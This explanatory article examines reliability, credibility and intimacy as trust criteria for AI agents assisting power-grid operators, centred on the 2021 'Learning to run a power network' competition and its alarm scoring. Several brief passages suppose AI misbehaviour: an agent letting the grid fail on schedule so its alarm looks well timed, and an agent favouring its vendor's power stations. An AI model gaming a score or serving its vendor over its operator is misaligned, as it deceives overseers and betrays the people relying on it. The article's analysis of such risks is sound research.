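# Reliability, credibility and intimacy as criteria for trusting AI agents that work alongside human operators

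## The three criteria and where they come from

Reliability, credibility and intimacy are three proposed conditions for trusting an AI agent that works alongside a human operator. Here, an agent is a software system that chooses actions in sequence and either proposes them or carries them out. The operator is the person responsible for running a live system, such as a power grid, a railway or a sector of airspace. Marot, Donnot and colleagues proposed these conditions for grid control rooms in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). They borrowed the terms from a formula that management consultants use to explain why clients trust one adviser over another, designed a public competition around them, and judged the winning agents not yet trustworthy enough.

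The group came from RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, and from research institutes and universities in Ireland, the United States and the Netherlands. They focused on assistants, which propose actions and leave the decision to a person, and did not expect anyone to hand a grid over to an autonomous agent soon. An assistant is of little use if the person ignores it or approves everything it proposes.

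### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and accuracy

Suppose a power line is carrying more current than its thermal limit allows. If the overload lasts too long (fifteen minutes, say), the line disconnects automatically and its power moves onto other lines, some of which may then overload. An agent proposes changing the connections inside one substation so that the power takes another route, which is cheap. Ordering power stations to change their output might also work, but it costs more. The operator can accept the proposal, check it (by running it through a simulator, for instance) or override it and do something else, but has less than fifteen minutes to act.

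People who talk about "trusting the AI" could mean its accuracy, its trustworthiness, the operator's trust in it or her reliance on it. Accuracy is the share of tasks the agent gets right. If it dealt correctly with 95 of the 100 overloads in its test set, its accuracy is 95%, but the operator can't tell from that average whether the overload in front of her resembles the 95 or the 5. Trustworthiness covers the properties of the agent that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Trust is the operator's willingness to be vulnerable to the agent's actions, in the belief that it will act in her interest. Reliance is what she then does, which is to accept, check or override the agent's actions.

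An agent's properties, an operator's trust in it and her reliance on it often don't match. Two operators can trust the same agent to different degrees because some people trust more readily than others. An operator with two minutes left may accept a proposal from an agent she distrusts because she has no better option. Another may check every proposal from an agent she trusts completely because the rules require it. A log of accepted proposals therefore records reliance and is only indirect evidence of trust.

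The definition of trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people in firms. It defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting, and it holds whether or not that person can watch or control the other party. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) credits this model as one of the first to separate trust from trustworthiness, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) names it as one of the two psychological models that have most shaped the discussion of trust.

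Three distinctions in the 1995 article apply directly to the control room. First, trust is a willingness to take a risk, which is different from taking it. Second, people can cooperate without trust, for example when a powerful manager would punish bad behaviour. Third, predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict him perfectly, so they will not risk telling him anything. An agent that mishandled every overload in the same way would also be predictable in this sense.

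Marot and colleagues shortened the definition to say that humans trust an agent if they believe that it will act in their best interest and they accept vulnerability to its actions. This replaces the expectation of a particular action with a general belief about whose interest the agent serves. It also drops the clause about monitoring, which is a pity, because that clause suits their aim of an agent that spares the operator constant supervision. The loss of the particular action matters more in practice. Toreini and colleagues' *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (2019), which the grid researchers cite, recommends a conditional form, in which A trusts B to do X when Z pertains. Saying only that an operator trusts an agent is too coarse, because she might trust it to relieve a single overloaded line on a calm weekday but not trust it at all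 in a storm that has already taken out two others.

Philosophers have a more basic complaint. Tallant and Donati (2019), in *Trust*, argue that the 1995 definition lets in cases that are not trust. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley: a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and others come to count on the leftovers. They are vulnerable to going hungry, they expect him to bring food that matters to them, and they cannot control whether he does. The definition fits. Yet if he ate everything himself one day he would owe nobody an apology, and it would be odd to feel betrayed. Tallant and Donati call this mere reliance, the attitude one has to a shelf that holds up a vase. (They use "reliance" for an attitude; here it always means the operator's conduct.)

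Whether an agent is more like a colleague or more like a shelf probably matters less to the operator than to a philosopher. The operator needs to know when to act on a proposal, whether or not she would be entitled to resent a bad one. The objection does apply to the grid researchers' wording, however. Their definition requires the operator to believe that an agent acts in someone's best interest. Nobody believes that of a shelf, so the definition requires more than confidence that the agent is reliable.

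### The trust equation

The formula behind the three criteria comes from another trade altogether. Maister, Green and Galford published it in 2000 in *The Trusted Advisor*, a book about relationships between professional advisers and their clients. It reads:

trustworthiness = (credibility + reliability + intimacy) / self-orientation

*The Trust Equation* (Green, 2008) describes credibility as a matter of words and credentials, or whether the client can believe what the adviser says. Reliability is whether the adviser's actions are consistent and match those words. Intimacy is how safe the client feels sharing things with the adviser. Self-orientation, the only term in the equation's denominator, covers both selfishness and inattention, since an adviser absorbed in his own wish to succeed listens badly even if he is not greedy.

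*Understanding the trust equation*, from Charles Green's firm Trusted Advisor Associates, illustrates its terms with sample sentences. A client who accepts what a lawyer says about intellectual property finds the lawyer credible. A supplier who promises delivery tomorrow and then delivers is reliable. Intimacy lets a person share sensitive information with someone who has never broken a confidence and would never embarrass them with it. Someone too worried about how others perceive him to pay attention has high self-orientation.

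A client might score an adviser from 1 to 10 on each term and give him 7 for credibility, 8 for reliability and 3 for intimacy, for a sum of 18. If she scores his self-orientation at 2, the result is 18 / 2 = 9. If she scores it at 6, the result is 18 / 6 = 3, which is two thirds lower even though he is as expert and punctual as before. Higher scores on the other three terms could not make up the difference, because he would need a sum of 54 to return to 9 and the maximum is 30.

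In the numerator, by contrast, an extra point for reliability exactly makes up for a missing point for intimacy, and the same holds for any other pair of the three criteria. An adviser who scores 6 on each totals 18, as does one who scores 10, 7 and 1. The formula assumes that clients weigh the criteria this way, but whether they do is an empirical question.

The result also has no natural units. If each term is scored from 1 to 10, the result can range from 0.3 to 30. PMI's *Creating differentiation*, a guide for project managers, scores each term from 1 to 100, so the result can range from 0.03 to 300. A result of 9 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale, and high results depend largely on how close to 1 the scorer is willing to rate self-orientation.

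A more awkward problem is that the left-hand side of the equation is defined inconsistently. The web version of Green's primer, Trusted Advisor Associates' *The Trust Equation*, defines it in a single line as both trustworthiness and how much the client trusts the seller. A teaching handout, Imperial College London's *Using the Trust Equation*, defines it as trust and treats credibility, reliability and self-orientation as perceptions. Trust and trustworthiness are different quantities, since a gifted swindler seems credible, reliable and unselfish but is not trustworthy. For an agent, measuring trustworthiness requires testing the software, while measuring trust requires questioning the operator, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

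### What evidence there is for the equation

The equation was a tool for clients judging sellers and consultants, and for consultants who wanted to do better with clients. *Three Trust Models*, a chapter in a later Trusted Advisor book, describes the firm's models as a distillation of its work with professionals around the world. The equation began with that experience rather than with data, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis.

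Trusted Advisor Associates' *How Trustworthy Are You?* describes the firm's test, a self-assessment quiz with 20 questions, five for each term. The firm's *The Trust Quotient* reports on a 2010 study of more than 12,000 responses to it. Reliability was the highest or joint highest score for 53 per cent of respondents. Women rated themselves a little higher than men, mostly because of intimacy, and older people rated themselves higher than younger ones. The firm concludes from these data that credibility, in the sense of credentials and skill, does least to build trust, and that training in intimacy is the best approach for most organisations.

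Data of this kind do not support the conclusions. The reported findings include no clients, so they show how professionals see themselves. There is also no independent measure of trust against which to test the four terms. According to posts that link to Trusted Advisor Associates' *Think More Expertise Will Make You More Trusted?*, intimacy is the term most associated with high trust scores. But the trust score is calculated partly from intimacy, so some association is guaranteed, and the term that varies most between people will tend to show the strongest one.

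It is unclear whether the quiz calculates the equation. Pinney Insurance's *How to Earn Your Client's Trust*, a second-hand summary and not a strong source, gives a range of possible scores from 20 to 100, with an average of 82.9. Adding up twenty answers worth one to five points each would give exactly that range. Putting the same answers into the equation, with 5 to 25 points per term, would give scores from 0.6 to 15. If the summary is right, the large sample provides evidence about a sum of twenty self-ratings, but very little about dividing by self-orientation, the formula's most distinctive feature.

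No independent study seems to have compared advisers' scores on the four terms with what their clients felt or did. The nearest academic work uses other models. *The Science of Building Trust and Commitment in Financial Planning* (2022) takes the client's point of view, and its results support Morgan and Hunt's 1994 theory of trust and commitment. Cruciani, Gardenal and Rigoni (2018), in *Why do you trust me?*, surveyed 1,184 Italian financial advisers and fitted a model with two sources of trustworthiness, one professional (such as returns, costs and range of products) and one relational (such as meetings and informality). They report support for the model, with the professional part mattering most for advisers at firms new to the market, but their survey also relied on advisers' answers rather than clients'. Their paper's most relevant figures on clients come from a 2016 report on Italian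 households' investments, which found that almost 40 per cent of investors with at least one risky asset chose an adviser because he inspired confidence or came recommended, and fewer than 20 per cent because of competence.

There is decent reason to think that clients of human advisers care about more than competence, which is the general idea behind the equation. But almost no evidence supports using these four terms with equal weights and a division. None of the evidence concerns operators or machines, so anyone who uses the terms in a control room has to justify them separately for that setting.

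### The terms restated for an agent

Marot and colleagues say an agent gains credibility when it is transparent and explains the actions it proposes. They cite earlier work on emergency grid control that used a series of summary plots to explain the agent's actions to a human. They also accept that a perfect agent would need no transparency to be credible, and that a model can be trustworthy without being explainable. Unlike Green's use of the term, theirs leaves out credentials and truthfulness. The omission of truthfulness is more worrying, because an agent could give the operator with the overloaded line a perfectly clear but false explanation of why the substation change will work.

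Reliability, as in Green's definition, is mainly about consistent action. A reliable agent works consistently in situations that are the same as or similar to those it met in training, and it generalises well beyond them. If it proposes one remedy for an overload today and a different one for the same overload tomorrow, its reliability falls. Marot and colleagues add that the agent should "know" the limits of its own capabilities, and they describe two ways to make those limits visible. In the passive way, the agent attaches a level of confidence to every proposal and leaves the user to act accordingly. In the active way, it sends a warning when confidence is low, much as an automated car tells its driver to take over. They suspect that the two ways affect trust differently, even though they may convey the same information. Showing limits also overlaps with credibility, which concerns what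 the agent says, and they expect warnings to raise both.

Of the three criteria, intimacy changes most. Green originally meant the safety of confiding in someone, which has no obvious counterpart here because the operator has nothing to confide. In the 2021 paper, intimacy is a working relationship that grows with time, as it does between people, so it has to be considered over the agent's whole life, from design through development to deployment. A wrong proposal that conflicts with the operator's expectations can set the relationship back, and lost trust is hard to restore. An unusual proposal that turns out well can become part of the operator's own repertoire. Marot and colleagues also want the agent to take account of the operator's mental state.

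Marot and colleagues attribute their three conditions to the trust equation but never mention its fourth term, self-orientation. The omission is odd because their own definition of trust depends on the belief that the agent acts in the human's best interest, and self-orientation deals with whose interest comes first. The consultants at Trusted Advisor Associates hold that intimacy and self-orientation are both "exclusively human", so their view does not explain why Marot and colleagues kept one and left out the other. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (2026), which applies the equation to work that language models and human experts do together, keeps both, with self-orientation as a term for self-serving purpose. It weights each of the four terms, adds them up and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and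 1.

The grid researchers also changed the form of the equation, without saying so. Instead of adding the three terms, they require all three to be high before a human can trust an agent. In their example, an ordinary agent takes no account of the operator's state, so it never reaches the minimum level of intimacy and she can never fully trust it. This rule is much stricter than Green's. If we ignore self-orientation, an agent that scores 7, 8 and 3 has a higher sum than one that scores 5 on everything, 18 to 15. But if each term must be at least 5, only the second agent passes.

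## How a power-grid competition scored agents on the three criteria

The best argument for the three criteria comes from Marot and colleagues, who expect a grid-control agent to keep making mistakes but think it could still become trustworthy if the operator knows when to take over.

A hypothetical example shows why alarms can be useful to an operator. One agent handles 95 of 100 overloads correctly and raises an alarm in ten cases, which include four of its five mistakes. The operator studies those ten and accepts the other ninety proposals, so she misses one mistake. A second agent handles 97 correctly but never raises an alarm. She can't tell which three proposals are wrong, so she must either check all hundred or let the three mistakes through. The less accurate agent is more useful to her, as long as she has time to study the flagged cases and gets them right.

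Operators can't realistically fall back on checking everything. Constant supervision may be physiologically impossible, as Marot and colleagues point out, and people who supervise a highly automated system can drift "out of the loop". When they suddenly have to step in, they don't know what the problem is or where it began. Frequent alarms don't solve this problem, because an agent has to choose when to interrupt if it is to be a good partner.

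The 2021 competition defined each criterion as a behavior. For reliability, an agent should raise an alarm when it has low confidence in its own actions. For credibility, it should raise the alarm at a useful time and identify the part of the grid that has the problem. For intimacy, it should stay within a budget that represents the operator's attention. Marot and colleagues chart the goal on two axes, how well an agent runs the grid and how many of its own failures it predicts. Earlier competitions had improved agents only on the first axis. As a first approximation, Marot and colleagues expect operators to trust an agent that does well on both.

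### The grid and its opponent

RTE launched the series "Learning to run a power network" in 2019, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). It wanted researchers to try controlling a grid with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. The 2020 edition tested whether agents could withstand the loss of lines and adapt to an unfamiliar mix of power stations. The slides for a 2022 talk, *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022), list trust, robustness and adaptability as desired features of an assistant.

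The edition on trust ran in the summer and autumn of 2021 as part of a conference on automated planning and drew 100 participants. CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), the competition's web page, lists a $13,000 reward. Entrants could test their agents repeatedly on one set of data, but the organisers ran each final submission only once on a private set, which made it harder to win by tuning an agent to the test.

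The grid was one third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard synthetic grid (a bus is a point where lines, power stations and consumers connect). Renewables supplied up to 20% of its energy. Each agent had to run the grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, or 2,016 steps a week. At every step the agent saw the full state of the grid and could simulate an action before taking it. It had more than 70,000 discrete actions to choose from, mostly ways of rearranging connections, and could also adjust power stations' output at a cost.

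Several rules kept the game close to real operations. The agent could rearrange only one substation per step, and after using a piece of equipment it had to wait, for example fifteen minutes, before using it again. A line that had dropped out stayed out for hours. If any consumers at a substation lost power, this counted as a blackout and ended the scenario.

An opponent built into the simulation cut power lines at random times, about once a day on average, for two to eight hours each time. It cut one line at a time from a list of ten, favouring heavily loaded lines because they are generally the most likely to fail. The times and durations were the same for every entrant, but the lines could differ. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, part of the documentation of RTE's open-source grid simulator, relates the opponent to "N-1 security", a rule that many grid companies follow so that their grid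 can withstand the loss of a single element.

The agents' operating score, carried over from the previous year, measured how well they ran the grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot et al., 2021) describes its scale. An agent that blacks out the grid at the start gets −100, and one that matches an agent that never acts gets 0. Completing the week earns 80, and saving a further 20% of operating costs brings the score to 100.

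### The attention budget and the alarm score

The competition represents the operator as a number, the attention budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit. Steps without an alarm restore the budget at a rate of 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum budget of 3. An agent with less than 1 unit left can't raise an alarm.

At that rate, the budget takes sixteen hours to recover from one alarm. Three alarms in quick succession empty a full budget, which then takes two days without alarms to refill. Even an agent that starts the week with a full budget can raise only 13 alarms in seven days, so it can't raise one as a precaution whenever a line is busy.

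After each week the agent received an alarm score. If it avoided a blackout, it got 100 points whether or not it had raised an alarm. If the grid blacked out, its score depended on how long before the blackout it had raised the alarm. Marot and colleagues set the best time at 35 minutes, which they thought would give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. Alarms in the last 10 minutes came too late to count, and alarms more than 60 minutes ahead were not selective enough. The agent lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm.

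Each alarm also had to name one of three regions of the grid. Naming the wrong one multiplied the points by 0.67. If an agent raised several valid alarms, only the best counted.

The final score combined the two parts:

total = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating score

Alarms mattered more than their weight suggests. The alarm score ranges from −200 to 100, so after weighting it can move the total by 90 points. The operating score ranges from −100 to 100 and can move the total by 140. Alarms therefore account for nearly two fifths of the total's possible range.

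### One alarm worked through

Suppose an agent raises an alarm eight steps, or 40 minutes, before a blackout and names the wrong region. The formula that Marot and colleagues print is

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − d| / 25) × r

where d is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and r is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for the wrong one. The alarm is 5 minutes away from the best time, and 5/25 is 0.2, so it keeps 80 points for timing. Multiplying by two thirds leaves about 53.

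In the results, however, alarms at exactly this distance have 64 points. The journal version, which Marot and colleagues published in 2022, prints the same formula and the same results, so it doesn't resolve the difference. The code does. Grid2Op includes a reward for training agents on alarms, and in that reward the points fall off with the square of the distance from the best time:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − d) / 25)²) × r

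The square of 0.2 is 0.04, which leaves 96 points for timing and 64 after the reduction for the region. The squared version also fits every other published value.

| Alarm before blackout | Printed formula, wrong region | Squared formula, wrong region | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 minutes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 minutes | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
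| 45 minutes | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The squared curve is more forgiving near the best time, which is sensible, since an operator would hardly notice whether she had 35 minutes or 40. (The training reward halves the points for a wrong region by default, whereas the published scores fit a factor of two thirds.)

The edge of the window matters more. As printed, the formula gives 0 points to an alarm sent exactly 10 minutes before a blackout. Grid2Op's training reward treats an alarm worth 0 points as no alarm, and so do the published results, where every alarm sent two five-minute steps ahead scores −200. Since the simulation moves in these steps, the real window runs from 15 to 55 minutes before a blackout. An alarm for the wrong region earns 24 points if sent 15 minutes ahead, but any alarm sent 10 minutes ahead loses 200.

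### What the agents did

An agent called Xd_silly won with a total of 57.45, ahead of SupremaciaChina with 47.63. Marot and colleagues list the top five as follows.

| Agent | Total | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

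The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. Each failed in the other eight, and seven of those weeks were the same for both. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its blackouts and SupremaciaChina before four.

Both agents reused actions that the winner of the 2020 edition had learned. Xd_silly added a neural network that quickly predicted how an action would change the spare capacity on each line. It used these predictions to search for promising sequences of up to four actions, then ran the best candidates through the full simulator. It raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. SupremaciaChina relied more on rules and didn't plan ahead in this way. It used rules to detect overloads and missing lines, and a learned model to estimate how appropriate an alarm would be. Adding that model to the rules improved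 its alarm score by a few points in tests before the final.

The difference shows in how they used the operator's attention. Xd_silly raised 0.63 alarms a day and kept an average attention budget of 2.5 out of 3. SupremaciaChina raised 0.78 a day, and its budget was below 1, too low to raise an alarm, 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Xd_silly. Both agents averaged well under the 1.5 alarms a day that the budget could sustain, but their budgets ran low when they raised alarms close together.

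In one January week, SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and then ran out of budget for more. It went on to make a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout. Marot and colleagues comment that these changes seemed to have no clear direction. Xd_silly survived the same stretch with four actions and lasted until 95 minutes before the end of the week. It still had enough budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes before it failed.

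In two other weeks, both agents raised their last alarms close to the ideal time, but this was partly luck. Marot and colleagues note that both had run out of budget and would probably have raised another alarm if they could.

According to the published points, only one of the two agents' nine valid alarms earned full marks for its region. Picking one of the three regions at random would get about three right on average. Some of the other eight alarms may have named more than one region rather than the wrong one, which earns no bonus in Grid2Op's training reward, but such an alarm would hardly be more helpful to an operator. Nine cases are too few to conclude that the agents did worse than chance, but there is no sign that they did better.

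The 200-point penalties, however, make the agents' warnings look worse than they were. Seven blackouts brought a penalty, and in six of them the agent's best alarm came exactly ten minutes ahead, one time step too late. The winner raised an alarm at least ten minutes before every blackout it had. If the late alarms had earned 0 points, as the printed formula implies, each agent's alarm score would have been 25 points higher. Whether a ten-minute warning is useful depends on what an operator can do in that time, and Marot and colleagues chose the limit by judgement.

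The published figures are also inconsistent. Combining 16 full scores with the points listed for the eight failures gives alarm scores of about 55 for the winner and 41 for the runner-up, not the 51.94 and 31.17 on the leaderboard. Marot and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. It doesn't affect the order, but it is a reason to give little weight to small differences in score.

### The verdict on the winners

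Marot and colleagues judged the two agents good on reliability, because the agents ran the grid well and could raise alarms before they failed. They found that both agents mostly failed on credibility, because the agents were not selective enough about the time or place of their alarms, and that both were limited on intimacy, because the agents took too little account of the attention budget. They concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

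The finding on credibility has the best support, because the agents so rarely named the right region. The finding on reliability is generous, since blacking out the grid in a third of the weeks would be disastrous in a control room and is good only compared with the results of other agents under frequent attack. The finding on intimacy fits SupremaciaChina much better than Xd_silly, which almost always had enough budget for another alarm.

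The three findings also rely on overlapping evidence, so they are not independent. Raising alarms before failures counts in the agents' favour under reliability, but the timing of those alarms counts against them under credibility. The findings are expert interpretations of the agents' behaviour, and other experts could interpret it differently.

### The agent that did nothing

Since both winners had used rules to decide when to raise alarms, Marot and colleagues tested whether better rules would be enough. They split an agent into a part that acts and a part that raises alarms, and gave the same alarm rules to two very different actors. One never took any action, and the other was an expert agent that relied heavily on simulation to find remedies. Both faced 24 scenarios, this time a month long.

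The first set of rules raised an alarm for the region of an overloaded line if another line was out of service. With these rules, the inactive agent gave valid alarms in 14 of the 24 scenarios and the expert agent in 10. An improved set also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might cut, and raised an alarm if the result looked dangerous and no alarm had gone out recently. This increased the inactive agent's total to 21 but the expert agent's to only 13, and neither agent completed any of the scenarios.

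The agent that did nothing was therefore far better at predicting its own failures. If a line is missing, another is overloaded and nobody acts, a blackout is close to certain. The expert agent solved many of these problems itself, but the rules didn't account for this, so the attention budget was used on overloads that the agent was about to fix. There might then be none left for an overload it couldn't fix. Its failures were probably also harder to foresee, because it prevented the ones that were easy to predict.

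This result is a problem for the two-axis chart, because an agent can get a high alarm score by standing by and correctly announcing blackouts, which does nothing for the operator. Under the competition's formula, 21 valid alarms and three unwarned blackouts could give the inactive agent an alarm score of up to 62.5, above the winner's 51.94, though the longer scenarios make that comparison rough. The expert agent, with 13 valid alarms, could score no more than −37.5.

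The competition's total score guarded against this. An agent that never acts has an operating score of 0, so even perfect alarms would give it a total of only 30. The share of failures an agent predicts is still a poor measure on its own, because an agent can raise it by failing in more obvious ways.

Marot and colleagues also checked whether an agent that had just raised an alarm would let the grid fail on schedule to make the alarm well timed. They saw no sign of this in the winners' failures. The check was worthwhile because an agent trained on a score like this one might learn such a trick even if nobody had designed it to.

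They concluded that rules are not enough and that agents may need to learn when to raise alarms. The experiment supports at least the weaker claim that the part of an agent that raises alarms needs information about what the part that acts can do. Xd_silly linked the two by making the alarm depend on whether the search for a remedy had failed.

### Whether the score measured trust

Marot and colleagues say the results validate their framework, because the agents with the highest total scores did well at both running the grid and raising alarms. The results show that entrants responded to the incentive, but they are much weaker evidence that the alarm score measures trust.

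The main problem is that an agent earns full alarm points for any week it survives. Marot and colleagues argue that avoiding a blackout is always better than predicting one. That is a reasonable basis for picking a winner, but it means the score measures performance as well as trust. An agent that survived every week and never raised an alarm would score 100, the same as one that failed every week but gave perfect warnings. For each of the two leading agents, about 67 points came from the 16 weeks it survived. Over the eight failed weeks alone, the published points average about −34 for the winner and −77 for the runner-up.

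The top five agents rank in the same order on both scores, partly because of how the scores are calculated, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scores were independent. The alarm score still adds some information. The two leading agents survived the same number of weeks, so the difference between their alarm scores must come from the warnings. That difference is based on very few cases, since the winner had only one more valid alarm than the runner-up and identified one region correctly instead of none.

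The score also did not directly penalize needless alarms. If the winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day over its whole run of roughly 132 simulated days, it raised about 83 alarms. Five blackouts came with a valid warning, or one for every 16 or 17 alarms. The runner-up had about one for every 26. The remaining alarms were not all necessarily mistakes, since the agent may have been right to doubt itself and then found a way out. Still, an operator who interrupted her work 16 times for each warning that mattered might well change her view of the agent, and the score would not reflect that.

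The largest gap in the design is that a formula stood in for the operator. Nobody from a control room took part, and tests with real operators were left to later work such as the European project AI4REALNET. The formula is also much cruder than the idea behind it. Marot and colleagues wrote that intimacy should rise after a relevant warning, fall after an irrelevant one and fall sharply after a failure without warning. In the competition, the formula deducted the same amount for every alarm, relevant or not. A blackout ended the scenario, so a failure without warning could not reduce intimacy afterwards. The number tracks how recently the agent has interrupted, which is a fair stand-in for workload but has little to do with a relationship that grows over time.

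In the argument for the three criteria, an alarm is valuable because the operator takes over and does something better. In the competition, nobody took over after an alarm, so even an excellent warning could not prevent a blackout. The competition therefore tested whether agents could predict their failures, but not whether a person could use the predictions.

The competition also did not score the three criteria separately. The official scoring code, which Grid2Op makes public, computes an operating score, an alarm score and their weighted sum for each week. The alarm score depends on timing, region and attention. Two agents could get the same alarm score in different ways, for instance one by naming the right region a little late and the other by naming the wrong region on time. Marot and colleagues would have needed a separate score and a minimum for each criterion to apply their own rule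 that all three must be high.

The region test was better than the definition of credibility it served, because that definition leaves out truthfulness. An agent earned full points for naming a region only if the trouble was there. Choosing one of three regions explains very little, but the simulator could check the choice against what happened next.

### Later editions

The theme of the 2022 edition was the future energy supply. Its design paper, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, describes RTE's scenarios for a carbon-neutral system by 2050, with no fossil-fuelled power stations, more renewable and nuclear energy, and batteries. Van der Sar and colleagues report that a 2023 edition at Delft had the same theme.

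Another 2023 edition, with the Île-de-France region, kept the idea of a warning but changed what the agent had to predict. According to Grid2Op (2023), the official score combined operating costs, the use of renewable energy and a new kind of warning called an alert. *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), by Artelys, a company that took part, adds that limiting the carbon emissions of an agent's remedies was a key objective.

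In 2021, an alarm warned of a coming blackout, and the best time to send it was 35 minutes ahead. Agents couldn't do this when the cause was a random attack that hadn't happened yet, and many of the late alarms came just after the opponent had cut an important high-voltage line. An alert instead names a particular line and means that the agent may not cope if that line is lost. The agent has to send it before the attack but doesn't have to predict when the attack will come. An example agent in Grid2Op simulates the loss of each line that the opponent could cut and sends alerts for the worst cases, much as the improved rules had done in the 2021 follow-up.

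This is more useful to an operator because she learns when to stop relying on the agent and can prepare for the loss of that line while the grid is still stable. Relying on the agent in this way is close to the conditional trust that Toreini and colleagues recommend.

Alerts also put a price on crying wolf. In the training reward that Grid2Op provides, the simulator judges the agent once for each attack, by whether a blackout follows within an hour. With the default settings, an agent that sent an alert before a blackout gets 2 points, and one that stayed silent loses 10. If the grid survives, a needless alert costs 1 point and justified silence earns 1. The reward has no attention budget. (These are settings for training and need not match the official score.)

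The four numbers imply a threshold for sending an alert. Let p be the probability that losing a certain line leads to a blackout. An alert then earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, and staying silent earns −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p. The alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%, so an agent trained on this reward should send one even when it will probably avoid a blackout. If the penalty for a needless alert were 3 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 25%. The right penalty depends on how much a needless alert burdens a working operator, which the simulator can't measure.

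## Other accounts of what makes an agent trustworthy

Marot and colleagues took their three criteria from consulting. Researchers who study human-AI teams usually start from other lists of conditions, and some doubt that a list is the right approach. Several philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine.

The choice of account matters because an agent can meet the criteria of one and fail those of another. An agent might relieve nearly every overload, explain each proposal clearly and rarely interrupt, but whenever two power stations could solve a problem equally well, pick the one owned by the company that sold the agent. It could score well on reliability, credibility and intimacy, but few operators would go on trusting it once they noticed this bias.

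### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Marot and colleagues took their definition of trust from the 1995 article by Mayer and colleagues, which also names three grounds for trusting someone. *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) summarises these as ability, which is competence at the task in question; benevolence, which is good intentions that go beyond self-interest; and integrity, which is moral and just conduct, including consistency, predictability and honesty. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats the 1995 article's definition of trust as the foundation for research on such teams. Marot and colleagues used the consultants' formula instead of the article's three grounds and didn't say why.

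For an operator, ability means whether the agent can relieve the overload. Integrity overlaps with reliability because it includes consistency, but it also includes honesty, which the grid researchers' definition of credibility leaves out. The agent that favours one power station lacks benevolence.

The best argument for this account is that an agent can do well on one of the three grounds and poorly on another, which a single rating of trustworthiness would hide. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) treats each ground as a separate scale whose weight depends on the task, with ability often counting most in technical work and integrity in ethically sensitive work. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares two weapon systems and notes that the one that strikes less reliably could be the more ethical, if features meant to limit collateral damage prevent some of its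 strikes.

People may not judge machines on exactly these three grounds. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports four dimensions of people's trust in such systems: competence, an emotional dimension, perceived risk, and one that combines benevolence and integrity. The people surveyed seem to have distinguished competence from decency without separating benevolence from integrity. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish performance trust from moral trust, noting that a system can be capable but deceptive. They divide moral trust into whether a system is ethical and whether it is sincere, and they think sincerity has become more important now that chatbots have a reputation for lying.

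The importance of morality to trust probably depends on the AI system. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for others, such as autonomous killer drones. An AI grid controller seems closer to Google Maps, though none of the study's participants were running a grid.

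More seriously, people can misjudge benevolence. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites earlier work in which social cues in an interface affected ratings of benevolence but not of ability or integrity. This is evidence that people judge benevolence separately, but it also means that a vendor might raise those ratings with a friendlier interface. Bisconti and colleagues describe a 2011 alternative by McKnight and colleagues that replaces ability, benevolence and integrity with functionality, reliability and helpfulness, so users can ask whether the technology is useful to them without judging its intentions.

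### Performance, process and purpose

According to the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation defines trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Whether the person then relies on the agent also depends on factors such as workload and self-confidence.

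In this account, people base their trust on what they understand about the agent's performance (how well it works), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). The goal is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the agent can do in the current situation. More trust is an improvement only if the operator trusted the agent too little before.

Knowing about an agent's process helps because a track record never covers every case. Xd_silly, for instance, planned up to twenty minutes ahead but did not explicitly allow for uncertainty over that time. An operator who knew this could be more careful when the wind was about to change, even if the agent had never failed in such weather. Knowing the agent's purpose also helps her judge when to be careful, because an agent built to relieve overloads may be of no use for other problems.

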